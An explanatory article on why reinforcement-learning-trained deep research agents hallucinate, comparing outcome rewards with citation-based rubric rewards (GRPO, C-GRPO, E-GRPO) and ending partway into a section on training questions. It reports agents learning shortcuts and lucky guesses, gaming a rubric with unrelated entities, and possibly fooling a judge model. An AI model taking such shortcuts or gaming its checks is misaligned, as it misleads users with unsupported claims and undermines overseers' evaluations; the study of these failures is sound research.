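# Hallucination in Deep Research Agents: How Unverified Answers and Thin Evidence Gathering Arise under Reinforcement Learning

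## What deep research agents are and how they are trained

A deep research agent is a language model that searches the web over many steps, reads what it finds, and writes an answer or a report with sources. A user might ask one to compare the evidence on two medicines, or to identify a footballer from four obscure facts, and come back twenty minutes later for the result. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of output in its definition, with a concise answer for questions that have one and a structured report with citations for open-ended questions. Agents that return only the short answer are usually called "search agents".

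Deep research agents hallucinate, meaning they state things that are false or that none of their sources support, and readers can easily miss these errors. Many of these agents learn to search through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score usually depends only on whether the final answer is right. It is an open empirical question how much this score teaches agents to skip checking, and how much hallucination has other causes.

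### The agent loop

The model writes some reasoning, then a request to a tool in an agreed format. Software around the model detects the request, runs it, and adds the result to the model's context, the text it takes as input. The model reasons about the result, makes another request, and continues until it writes a final answer. The full record of one run (the reasoning, the searches, what they returned, and the answer) is called a trajectory.

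Deep research agents use a small set of tools. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, give their agent three tools. A search tool returns the title, address and a short snippet of each matching page. An open tool shows the beginning of a page, up to 10,000 characters. A find tool looks for a keyword in the open page and returns the text around each match. An agent with these tools can answer from a snippet without opening any page, and it can open a long page without reaching the relevant paragraph.

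Other designs put a second model between the agent and the page. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent sends a web address and a question to a smaller language model, which reads the page and returns a brief answer. This saves a lot of space in the agent's context. But the agent never sees the page, so if the smaller model misreads it, the agent has nothing to check the answer against.

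The agent's context has a fixed length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and every page the agent reads uses some of it. Wan and colleagues allow 32,000 tokens and ten turns, counting the final answer as a turn. Zhang and colleagues train with 64,000 tokens, and a run that exceeds the limit on tokens or tool calls scores zero, however good its research was. Commercial products have far more room. OpenAI's agent took 5 to 30 minutes per question at launch, according to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025).

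### From OpenAI's deep research to Search-R1

That launch, in February 2025, is a reasonable starting date for deep research agents trained in this way. Earlier systems such as WebGPT and GopherCite had already learned from human ratings to cite sources. OpenAI trained its agent by reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks, from the first search to the finished answer. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), some of the training tasks had a reference answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric, a list of criteria for grading. A reasoning model graded both kinds.

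*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a much simpler, open recipe that many later papers build on or use as a comparison. The prompt instructs the model to reason, lets it search any number of times, and has it answer once it needs no more outside knowledge. Each search returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The run ends when the model answers or reaches a cap on the number of actions. The score is 1 if the answer string exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with no credit for anything else, including correct formatting.

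A trajectory mixes text that the model wrote with text that the search engine returned, and ordinary training would adjust the model towards producing both. Jin and colleagues mask the retrieved text, excluding it from the training objective, so that training changes only how the model produces its own reasoning, queries and answers. Without this masking, their larger model's average score across seven question sets dropped from 0.431 to 0.343.

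The trained system outperformed a comparison system that retrieved passages once and answered from them (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG), which scored 0.304 with the same larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. The number of searches per question also rose during training, so a reward for the right answer can by itself teach a model to search more. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, likewise used reinforcement learning to train a model to search without giving it any worked reasoning to imitate.

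Many teams now begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example trajectories. According to Li and colleagues, this stage teaches little more than the format of tool calls and the order of the steps, and the model learns the rest through reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned on 832 trajectories generated with another model and then ran reinforcement learning on 2,234 questions.

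### Outcome rewards and process rewards

A score like the one in Search-R1 is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches the reference. There are several ways to check for a match. Exact matching marks a correct answer wrong if its wording differs from the reference. The F1 score measures how many words the answer and the reference share, so a wrong answer can score well if it repeats most of the reference. A judge model is a language model that reads the question, the answer and the reference and decides whether the answer matches. Wan and colleagues found that switching from F1 to a judge model improved their agent substantially.

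A better judge makes fewer grading errors, but all three methods grade only the agent's final answer, and none uses what the agent read along the way.

A process reward is a score for how the agent reached the answer. It might be the share of the question's conditions that the cited pages support, or a score for each reasoning step. Process rewards take more work because a person or program has to judge the steps, and that judge can be wrong or manipulated. Jin and colleagues left them out of Search-R1 for simplicity.

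### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A training algorithm uses the reward, which is a number, to update the agent. In this field the algorithm is very often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second large model to predict how well a run will go and compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO doesn't use this second model. It runs the agent several times on the same question and compares their rewards.

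If the group has G runs with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of run i is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread around their mean. A positive advantage makes the text of that run more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. With an outcome reward, every token that the model wrote in the run gets the same advantage. A careful query and a careless assumption in the same trajectory rise or fall together.

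*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version for process rewards. Each step is scored when it ends, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. A bad step late in the run can lower the advantage of the tokens that led to it, even if the final answer is correct.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that if every reward is either 0 or 1 and k of the G runs are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G − k))/G. It is largest when half the runs are correct. When all are correct or all are wrong, the rewards are identical, so the standard deviation is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that round.

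### One question, two trajectories

Suppose an agent is asked an invented question, "Which river flows through the home town of the architect of the Hallam Ness lighthouse?" The question has three hops, or linked facts, because the agent must identify the architect to find the home town, and the home town to find the river. The reference answer is the Sorrel.

In one run, the agent searches for the lighthouse and opens a heritage register, which lists Edda Morrow as the architect. It searches for Morrow, opens a biography, and finds that Morrow came from Tarnby. It then looks up Tarnby in a gazetteer and reads that the Sorrel flows through it. The agent answers "the Sorrel" and cites the three pages.

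In another run, the agent makes the same first search but reads only the snippets. One of them names Morrow and mentions an office in Kelling. The agent wrongly assumes that Morrow came from Kelling, recalls from its training that Kelling lies on the Sorrel, and answers "the Sorrel". The answer happens to be correct because the river also passes through Morrow's actual hometown.

Suppose that the group has eight runs and that the other six failed. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, about 0.43. So:

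| Run | What the agent established | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every condition | All three facts, each from a page it read | 1 | (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73 |
| Guesses after one search | The architect's name, from a snippet | 1 | (1 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ +1.73 |
| Each of the other six | Varies | 0 | (0 − 0.25)/0.43 ≈ −0.58 |

Training reinforces the false assumption about Kelling as strongly as the visit to the biography. It also treats the six failures alike. If one of them searched thoroughly, found no page on Morrow's origins and declined to answer, it receives the same −0.58 as a run that named a river at random. Many kinds of graders reward guessing in this way. Zhang and colleagues name two routes to an undeserved reward, shortcuts that ignore some of the question's conditions and lucky hallucinations. The rewarded run that guessed is an example of both.

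Switching to a different algorithm does not obviously help. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division by the standard deviation. Both correct runs would then get +0.75. RLOO, another method, compares each run with the average of the other runs and would give both about +0.86. Any formula that uses only the rewards will treat the two runs the same, because their rewards are equal.

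Training can even favor the guess because it is shorter. The original GRPO divides each run's contribution by its number of tokens, another term that Dr. GRPO removes. If the checking run contains 1,000 tokens of the model's own writing and the guessing run contains 200, each token of the guess gets five times the weight. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all the tokens in the group. However, they give a zero to runs that exceed the limits, which only long searches risk doing.

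Outcome rewards do not necessarily train a model to guess, because training uses thousands of questions and guesses are usually wrong. If guessing finds the right river one time in five and checking finds it four times in five, the runs that check get a higher advantage on average, and the model shifts towards checking. This is presumably why searches became more frequent in Search-R1. But an outcome reward encourages gathering evidence only to the extent that the evidence makes a correct answer more likely. When the model already remembers the answer, or when one condition out of three is enough to identify it, extra searches don't increase the reward. How much the model learns to check therefore depends heavily on how often such shortcuts work on the training questions.

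### The ways a claim can fail

The guessing run ended with a true sentence, which is why it helps to keep apart several faults that tend to travel under one name. Sticking with the lighthouse, a report could go wrong like this:

- "Morrow came from Kelling." The claim is false.
- "The Sorrel flows through Morrow's home town", in a run where the agent never found out which town that was. The claim is true but unsupported: nothing that the agent retrieved or cited backs it.
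- "Morrow came from Tarnby", with a citation to the heritage register. The claim is true, and the biography supports it, but the register gives only the architect's name. The agent has attributed it to the wrong source.
- "Morrow came from Tarnby", with a citation to *Edda Morrow: A Life in Stone*, a book that nobody ever wrote. This is an invented reference.

A claim can also be supported but false, as when the biography itself has the wrong town and the agent copies and cites it faithfully. OpenAI acknowledged a weakness of this kind when it launched its agent, saying that the agent could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumours.

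A measured hallucination rate depends on the accuracy of the reference answers. When OpenAI tested its agent on questions about people, it found that the measured rate was too high because some reference answers were out of date. An agent that correctly listed more children of a famous person than the reference answer did would be marked wrong.

Published hallucination rates include different mixes of these faults. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations in which models must cite their claims, counts a claim as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the content, so a true sentence with a bad citation counts as a hallucination. It leaves out retrieval failures and faulty reasoning, which it treats as separate problems. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counts hallucinations across the whole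 trajectory, including the planning and the searches, so it can record one before the agent starts writing its report.

The measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on how hallucination is defined. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) distinguish wrong answers from answers that the system's documents do not support. They tested three commercial RAG products, one of which their employer sells, on 18 questions whose answers were missing from the documents, asking each question three times. The product built on Google's Gemini answered in 53 of the 54 trials, and 33 of those answers were correct. Its hallucination rate among the 53 answers was therefore 38% if only wrong answers count, and 100% if all unsupported answers count.

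"Fabrication" also varies in meaning. Fan and colleagues use it for made-up details credited to a real source, while Do Rosario and colleagues define a confident fabrication as a wrong answer that the system produced without support from its documents. Elsewhere it may mean an invented reference. A statement that an agent "hallucinates 30% of the time" therefore conveys very little without a definition of hallucination and an indication of whether the percentage refers to claims, citations, answers or whole reports.

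### Why searching the web is not enough

Search prevents most wrong answers on plain factual questions. In tests by Do Rosario and colleagues, a model without any documents answered about 56% of the questions incorrectly, while systems with retrieval answered 2–3% incorrectly. The questions were short, though, and for 982 of the 1,000, the testers had supplied a document containing the answer.

Fan and colleagues tested two leading models of late 2025 on open research questions, with and without web search. They reported wrong references separately from content that the source did not support, each as a share of the claims they checked.

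| Model | Reference failures, without → with search | Content failures, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% → 6.4% | 73.8% → 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% → 7.0% | 83.9% → 29.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references. It did much less for the link between the reference and the sentence in front of it. An example from the benchmark shows how small the slip can be. A model cited the paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that the set covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists and the citation details were right, but the paper asks for questions whose answers do not change over time. Only someone who opened it would notice. (The automatic judge agreed with human annotators on about 88% of such content decisions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

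Part of the explanation is that many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models in this test could not open from the links they had found. For these papers, they had only titles and snippets, which are enough to cite a paper correctly but often not enough to describe its contents correctly.

Finding good pages is not enough, because the model still has to use them. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested how well five models could detect, locate and correct hallucinations when given web search results. The search results helped all five models, but the stronger ones gained only a little. The weaker ones gained more but could still do worse than the best models did without search. The paper attributes the limits on these gains to the quality of the search results and the model's ability to filter and use them.

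The agent loop does not require statements in the final answer to come from retrieved pages. The model can draw on both the retrieved text in its context and what it learned in training, and it writes both in the same confident prose. It also generates citations as text, so whether a citation matches what the agent read depends on what the model has learned to do. An outcome reward is the same whether or not the citation matches.

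## Rewarding only the right answer shortens the search

An answer earns the same outcome reward whether or not the agent checked it, and checking uses tokens, so we would expect training on that reward to reduce checking. Zhang and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) tested this by training the same agents in two ways. One was plain GRPO with a reward for the right answer. The other, C-GRPO, adds a score for the evidence the agent cites, called Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR).

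The agents were the 4-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba. After fine-tuning, each agent went through the 2,234 training questions three times, making eight attempts at each question on every pass.

### The questions and a shortcut

The questions come from *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025). To build each question, a program takes a random walk of five to nine steps through a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. A language model then makes the names and dates along the path vaguer. The answer is an attribute of the last entity. Lu and colleagues discarded every question that GPT-4o, with basic search, got right in any of four tries.

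The remaining questions are hard, but they have a weakness as training material. The answer is at the end of the path, so an agent that recognises the last two or three links can answer without looking at the others.

One of these questions starts with a charity that raises money for three health organisations. One of them is a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse", and it later moved into a former religious college in a city of stone buildings that was once a national capital. The next clues lead from the city's buses to its intercity bus depot, the highway near the depot, and a scenic stretch of that highway along an international river. That stretch later became a separate road, and the answer is whoever took it over in the early 1970s.

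The 30B agent trained with GRPO correctly answered "the St. Lawrence Parks Commission" after 21 rounds. It had recognised the road as Ontario's Thousand Islands Parkway, and it cited the Wikipedia articles on the parkway and on Highway 401. It never identified the city. In its last reasoning, it considered Ottawa and St. Paul, then stopped trying to identify the city and settled for a source on the transfer of the road. The agent trained with C-GRPO worked for 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston, named the hospital and the charity, and cited sources for the whole chain.

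Many people would also have stopped at the parkway, and they would have been right. Stopping early leads to wrong answers when the last links don't identify anything by themselves. One question in BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose short answers are very hard to find, is about the nationality of a journalist whom a spy once helped with research for a novel. It includes a long series of clues about the spy and the spy's family. After 37 rounds, the GRPO agent had not found the spy. It picked David Ignatius, an American columnist who writes spy novels, and answered "American", reasoning that a different journalist would still be American. The citation for Ignatius's nationality was accurate. The C-GRPO agent took 54 rounds to find the spy, Nadezhda Ulanovskaya, and the journalist, who was Australian.

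Even in that run, the agent's source did not match one of the clues. According to the question, the spy's husband blew his cover to a group of foreign officers, but in the source an old acquaintance recognised him. The agent noted the mismatch in its reasoning and still cited the source in its answer.

Zhang and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases don't show how common shortcuts are. One has to look at the training curves for that.

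### Tool calls during training

At first the number of tool calls per run fell under both rewards. The fine-tuning stage had allowed trajectories of up to 128,000 tokens, twice the limit in reinforcement learning, so both agents had to learn to finish within the shorter limit. The number of calls then rose slightly under GRPO before falling again, while under C-GRPO it kept rising.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the decline as a local optimum, a way of behaving that no small change improves. A GRPO agent that answers from the last few links does well on the training questions. Checking one more condition would not raise its reward and would bring it closer to the token limit.

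The extra searching under C-GRPO did not cost correct answers. In the later part of training, its outcome reward was slightly above GRPO's.

### Why the harm appears with a longer budget

Zhang and colleagues tested every agent with its training budget of 64,000 tokens and again with 128,000. The table gives the 30B agent's accuracy in percent at both budgets. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and the other two are also sets of research questions with short answers.

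| Benchmark | Before RL | After GRPO | After C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 12.2 → 20.5 | 16.0 → 18.9 | 17.9 → 24.8 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 15.8 → 24.7 | 24.1 → 26.1 | 26.0 → 33.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 43.0 → 54.3 | 51.3 → 52.0 | 55.3 → 57.7 |
| GAIA | 46.0 → 50.8 | 51.1 → 51.1 | 53.7 → 56.3 |

GRPO raises the agent's BrowseComp score from 12.2% to 16.0% at the training budget. At twice that budget, however, the GRPO-trained agent scores 18.9%, below the 20.5% of the agent without reinforcement learning.

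The agent probably learned to stop early because that was a good policy under the old limit. With 64,000 tokens, an agent that checks everything will often run out of tokens and score zero, while one that answers from partial evidence is sometimes right. With 128,000 tokens, the agent has room to check and to finish, but it still stops early, and the questions it gets wrong are the hard ones that need a long search.

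The drop from 20.5% to 18.9% is weak evidence on its own. With 1,266 questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly 1.6 points, as large as the drop itself, and the GRPO agent scored slightly higher than the untrained one on BrowseComp-ZH and GAIA. The gap between 18.9% and 24.8% is too large to be explained by sampling error. GRPO much more consistently reduced the gain from a larger budget. Doubling the budget raised the 30B agent's scores by 4.8 to 11.3 points before reinforcement learning, but by only 0 to 2.9 points after GRPO. The 4B agent gained 6.4 to 10.3 points before and 0.3 to 1.8 after.

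Part of this is harmless, because an agent that already finishes within 64,000 tokens has few cut-off runs to complete when the limit goes up. But C-GRPO's agents trained under the same limit and gained more from the increase than GRPO's agents did, on all four benchmarks and at both sizes. The token limit alone therefore can't explain what GRPO lost.

### How CaRR scores a run

Before training starts, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the entities that the agent has to find. The lighthouse question from the previous section would give three:

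1. E1 designed the Hallam Ness lighthouse.
2. E1 came from E2.
3. E0 flows through E2.

E0 is the final answer. The facts stay the same throughout training and serve as the rubric. When a run ends, a judge model and a simple program score it in three steps.

First, the judge reads the final response and writes down the name the agent gave for each placeholder. If the response leaves an entity unnamed, every fact that involves it fails. The name does not have to be the one the question's author had in mind.

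Second, the program collects what the agent retrieved from the pages it cited, including search snippets, opened text and keyword matches. It uses at most 20 addresses, so an agent can't raise its score by citing everything. The judge fills the names into the facts and decides whether the collected text fully supports each fact.

Third, the program checks that the supported facts connect to the answer. It starts from E0, moves to every supported fact that mentions E0, then to the other entities in those facts, and so on. Supported facts that it can't reach this way don't count. The score is the fraction of the rubric's facts that pass all three steps.

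The guessing run in the lighthouse example passes the first step because its response names Morrow, Kelling and the Sorrel. If it cites the page whose snippet names Morrow as the architect, the first fact has support. The second fact has none, because it cites no page that places Morrow's origins in Kelling. The third has none either, because the model recalled it from its training. The one supported fact is about Morrow and has no supported link to the Sorrel, so the run scores 0 out of 3. The run that read all three pages scores 3 out of 3.

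### The mixed reward

C-GRPO combines the two scores as

R = (1 − α) · O + α · O · (S / S_max)

where O is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, S is the CaRR score, and S_max is the highest CaRR score in the group of runs. Zhang and colleagues set the weight α to 0.3. If 8 of 10 facts is the best that any run in a group managed, three of its runs might score as follows.

| Run | Calculation | Reward |
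|---|---|---|
| Correct, 8 of 10 facts | 0.7 + 0.3 × (0.8 / 0.8) | 1.0 |
| Correct, 4 of 10 facts | 0.7 + 0.3 × (0.4 / 0.8) | 0.85 |
| Wrong, any number of facts | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by S_max makes the bonus relative to the group, so a correct run with only 2 facts out of 10 still gets the full 1.0 if no other run has more.

The penalty for thin evidence is mild. In the lighthouse group, the checking run now gets a reward of 1.0, the lucky guess 0.7 and the six failures 0. The advantages of the first two are therefore about +2.10 and +1.30, instead of +1.73 for both. Training still reinforces the guess, but less than the checking run.

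The mixed reward has more effect on questions the agent usually gets right. If all eight runs find the answer, four by checking and four by guessing, the agent learns nothing under GRPO, while C-GRPO gives the four runs that checked +1 and the four that guessed −1. Much of the incentive to check therefore has to come from questions the agent can already answer.

### What happened when parts were missing

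Zhang and colleagues tested variants of the method on the 4B agent. The table gives accuracy in percent with 128,000 tokens.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| GRPO (weight 0) | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| C-GRPO, weight 0.1 | 13.0 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| C-GRPO, weight 0.3 | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
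| C-GRPO, weight 0.5 | 17.0 | 20.8 | 49.3 | 42.4 |
| Weight 0.3, no naming step | 16.5 | 23.2 | 50.7 | 46.6 |
| Weight 0.3, no connection check | 15.1 | 20.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| Weight 0.3, wrong answers also earn the evidence score | 13.3 | 14.0 | 40.3 | 40.8 |

Raising the weight to 0.5 lowered accuracy on every benchmark, though only slightly on BrowseComp. According to Zhang and colleagues, too large a weight distracts the model from finding the right answer. This is a little puzzling, since a wrong answer earns nothing at any weight. Perhaps agents that look for more evidence reach the token limit more often.

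Without the connection check, the agents learned to game the rubric by finding entities that fit single facts but had nothing to do with the answer. For example, "E1 came from E2" is true of any architect and that architect's home town, so an agent could satisfy it with any well-documented architect.

The variant that also rewarded evidence in wrong answers performed worst. It scored below plain GRPO on all four benchmarks, and below the agent with no reinforcement learning. The way GRPO calculates advantages explains much of this. Suppose six of eight runs exceed the token limit and score 0, and the other two give wrong answers with good citations and score 0.3 each. The mean is 0.075 and the standard deviation about 0.13, so the two wrong runs each get an advantage of +1.73. A correct run got the same advantage in the lighthouse example, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels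 the size of the reward. Zhang and colleagues report that groups with few correct runs or many overlong ones are common early in training.

### Can evidence in a wrong answer deserve credit?

This last result conflicts with an earlier method that Zhang and colleagues used as a baseline. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-grained Search Agent Supervision*, proposed E-GRPO, which gives partial reward to wrong answers in order to distinguish near misses from complete failures. A correct run gets 1, and a wrong run gets up to 0.3, depending on how many of the entities on the question's original path it mentioned in its reasoning, relative to the best run in the group. For example, if a question asks for the director of a film and the agent finds the right actor and the right film but the wrong director, it got most of the steps right.

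Zhao and colleagues first compared the correct and failed runs on each question. The correct runs mentioned more of these entities on 1,939 questions and fewer on 487. Training with E-GRPO then gave higher accuracy than GRPO on all four of their deep research benchmarks, although the gain for their 30B agent on BrowseComp was small, from 12.3% to 12.9%.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the two methods count different things. E-GRPO gives credit only for entities that are on the path to the answer. CaRR accepts any names the agent supplies if the cited pages support the statements about them, so a wrong run can score highly if the cited pages support each statement in its wrong chain. E-GRPO, however, looks for the entity's name in the agent's reasoning and requires no source, so a name recalled from training counts as much as one found on a page. Zhao and colleagues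 also leave overlong runs out of the update, although these runs still affect the group's mean.

Still, E-GRPO did not consistently beat GRPO when Zhang and colleagues used their own questions to train a 30B agent with each method. At 128,000 tokens, the agent did better with E-GRPO on two benchmarks and worse on the two BrowseComp sets.

*STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise by tracing each piece of supporting evidence to the step that first brought it up. That step gets extra credit if the run succeeds and a smaller penalty if it fails, but never a positive advantage in a failed run. Adding this method to GRPO raised accuracy by 2 points on BrowseComp, 5.5 on BrowseComp-ZH and 3 on xbench-DeepSearch.

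### How much the evidence counts can carry

Zhang and colleagues also measured directly how well the agents supported their answers. They took the BrowseComp questions that all the agents had solved within 64,000 tokens, wrote rubrics for them, and ran the three steps of CaRR on the 30B agents' responses. The questions averaged 10.1 facts each.

| Average per question | Before RL | GRPO | C-GRPO |
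|---|---|---|---|
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Facts with all entities named | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Facts that the cited pages support | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Supported facts connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Every agent had solved these questions, so differences in accuracy can't explain the pattern. The GRPO agent reached the same answers with less support than before reinforcement learning. This is the most direct evidence in the paper that an outcome reward reduces checking.

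The differences are small, though. A drop from 3.8 to 3.5 pages is about one page fewer for every three answers. The sample is at most about 150 questions, because the agent solved 12.2% of BrowseComp at this budget before reinforcement learning. The paper gives no margins of error. These questions are also the easiest in the benchmark, where a shortcut does the least harm.

A more serious problem is that the measurement is almost the same as the reward. C-GRPO trained the agent to raise this score, so the increase is unsurprising. GRPO's decline is more informative because neither agent in that comparison was trained on the rubric. But CaRR scores only what the final response names and cites. An agent gets no credit for a fact it checked but left out of the response, and an outcome reward gives it no reason to include such facts. The falling number of tool calls suggests that the GRPO agent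 did check less, but some of the 0.9-fact drop in support could come from less complete reporting.

The judge is another weak point. Zhang and colleagues tested it on ten trajectories containing 164 facts, and it matched human decisions on 95.1% of them. All ten trajectories came from the agent before reinforcement learning. C-GRPO then trained an agent against a judge of this kind for three passes over the questions, during which the agent might have learned to produce text that the judge wrongly accepts. Testing the judge on trajectories from the trained agent would have been more informative.

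Outsiders can do some of this work with the project's repository, THUDM's *CaRR* (2026), which includes the rubrics, the training code, and the fine-tuned and C-GRPO models. Its release notes don't list the GRPO models, so anyone who wants to examine the agent that took shortcuts will probably have to train one.

Accuracy at 128,000 tokens is the better argument for C-GRPO, because it doesn't depend on the rubric and so avoids most of these objections. However, the method applies less widely than its results might suggest, because it needs questions that spell out a chain of conditions, as synthetic ones do. A request to compare two medicines contains no such chain, so its rubric has to come from somewhere else. The training did carry over to some extent to DeepResearch Bench, which grades long reports. The 30B agent scored 37.5 there before reinforcement learning, 39.3 after GRPO and 42.0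 after C-GRPO.

### Does an outcome reward always shorten the search?

Another agent searched more after training with almost the same reward. Lu and colleagues had trained it on the same 2,234 questions a few months earlier, with a reward of 1 for a correct and properly formatted run, minus up to 0.1 for repetitive queries. On a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions, its average number of tool calls rose from 32.7 after fine-tuning to 36.3 after reinforcement learning, even though the repetition penalty by itself reduced calls by about 14%. They list "over-search" among the agent's limitations.

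The base model (QwQ-32B) and the fine-tuning trajectories were different. Lu and colleagues also counted calls on test questions, while Zhang and colleagues counted them during training. No experiment so far has shown which of these differences matters, but the contrasting results show that outcome rewards on these questions do not always lead to fewer searches.

Tool calls also rose during training in *DeepResearcher* (2025), and they were still rising for questions with four linked facts after levelling off for easier ones. *Beyond Turn Limits* (2025) reports that runs grew steadily longer as the reward rose from 0.45 to 0.60.

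In *LexiHorizon*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) point to the token limit as a cause. They trained a 9B agent twice with the same reward, once with a limit of 64,000 tokens and once with 128,000. Under the shorter limit, many runs reached the limit and tool use then fell sharply, even though the reward included a small bonus for tool calls in runs with an at least partly correct answer. Under the longer limit, tool use rose gradually and levelled off.

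This is an alternative to the shortcut explanation, but it only partly fits the case of Zhang and colleagues. In the short-limit run of Nong and colleagues, the reward fell to almost zero and a third of the final agent's runs produced no valid answer. That agent had broken down, whereas the GRPO agent was getting good rewards for its short searches. Lu and colleagues trained with a limit of only 51,200 tokens, and tool calls rose. A tight limit probably makes shortcuts more attractive without being enough to produce them.

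The number of searches an agent makes before reinforcement learning seems to matter as well. In *WebSeer* (2025), a model made about three calls per question before training. Fine-tuning on long trajectories raised this to a peak of ten, with some runs as long as fifty, and reinforcement learning then narrowed it to between five and eight. Both very short and very long runs became rare. If reinforcement learning moves the number of searches towards whatever earns the most reward on the training questions, agents that begin with too many will search less, and some of the searches they drop were useless.

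### Fewer searches and less evidence are different things

Xu and colleagues found that 83.5% of the steps in correct runs turned up none of the target evidence, so an agent could cut many of them without losing anything. In *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), for example, the average number of calls behind a correct answer fell from 28 to 24 on one version of BrowseComp and from 40 to 37 on the other, while accuracy rose by about 2 points. The paper attributes this to fewer redundant calls. A high number of calls doesn't prove that an agent checked its answer, either. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) notes that an agent may come across the answer early and then keep searching aimlessly.

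The number of calls therefore has to be read together with what the calls found. Evidence does go with accuracy: in the runs that Xu and colleagues analysed, the agent was right 69.1% of the time when it had verified a relation between entities, 30.8% when it had only found an entity, and 18.0% when it had found no target evidence at all. (Some of that 18% may be questions that the model could answer from memory.)

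Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *EG-GRPO*, tracked both numbers during training. They used the same two Qwen3 models as Zhang and colleagues but different questions, each with a list of the facts needed to answer it. In a sample of runs from 320 training questions, the median correct run found only 42% of these facts and the median incorrect run found 26%. So right answers based on thin evidence are normal in this kind of data, though an agent may sometimes have reached the answer by a legitimate route that the list doesn't cover.

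As in the study by Zhang and colleagues, GRPO sharply reduced tool calls in the 4B agent trained by Luo and colleagues, and the share of facts found did not consistently improve during training. Luo and colleagues also trained with 64,000 tokens and tested with 128,000, but they did not see the same harm at the longer budget. GRPO beat the fine-tuned agent on all five benchmarks at both model sizes. One reason may be that their fine-tuned 30B agent had less skill at long searches to lose, since it solved only 9.3% of BrowseComp, compared with 20.5% for the agent of Zhang and colleagues.

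C-GRPO also did less well when Luo and colleagues tested it. It beat GRPO in eight of ten comparisons, but on BrowseComp it scored 10.4% against GRPO's 10.3%, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found a gap of almost 6 points for the 30B agent. On the newer of two xbench sets, it scored below GRPO at both agent sizes. Luo and colleagues were promoting their own method, and researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, so this is not a clean replication. Still, the results suggest that the size of the benefit depends heavily on the questions and the starting agent.

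The paper's own method rewards the step at which each needed fact first appears. Tool calls also fell during training with this method, but more slowly than with GRPO, and the share of needed facts the agent found rose steadily.

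## Training questions that can be answered from memory

An outcome reward teaches an agent to skip evidence only if the agent can answer the training questions correctly without it. CaRR deals with this by giving a smaller reward for a correct answer with thin support. *FORT-Searcher* leaves the reward alone and changes the questions instead. It presents FORT, a method for building questions that an agent can't answer without the evidence, and a search agent trained on them.

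### Why a long question can have a short solution

Question writers often add clues to make a question harder. But an agent doesn't need to check every clue, only enough of them to rule out all the other answers. Let P be a set of clues that only the right answer satisfies. Let M(P) be the smallest number of retrievals that could turn up evidence for every clue in P, and D(P) the number of searches that have to happen one after another because each needs something that the last one revealed. An agent that never guesses and has no prior knowledge of the subject needs at least

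min over P of max(M(P), D(P))

retrievals. The minimum runs over all such sets of clues, so a single cheap set can make the question easy, however many other clues it contains.

The lighthouse question needs three searches in a row, for the architect, the home town and the river. If the heritage register also gave Morrow's home town, one search would find both the architect and the town. If the question named Morrow, the agent could skip the first search. An agent that remembered the answer might not need to search.

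*FORT-Searcher* identifies four shortcuts of this kind, and FORT has a countermeasure for each.

Sometimes one clue is enough to find the answer. One question asks for a year that meets four conditions, including a US network's first regular colour broadcast in the last week of June. The agent searched only for the broadcast, and after one search its main candidate was 1951. FORT therefore favours facts that reveal little about the answer on their own. If the answer were Marie Curie, it would use the fact that she worked at a French university rather than the fact that she won Nobel Prizes in two sciences.

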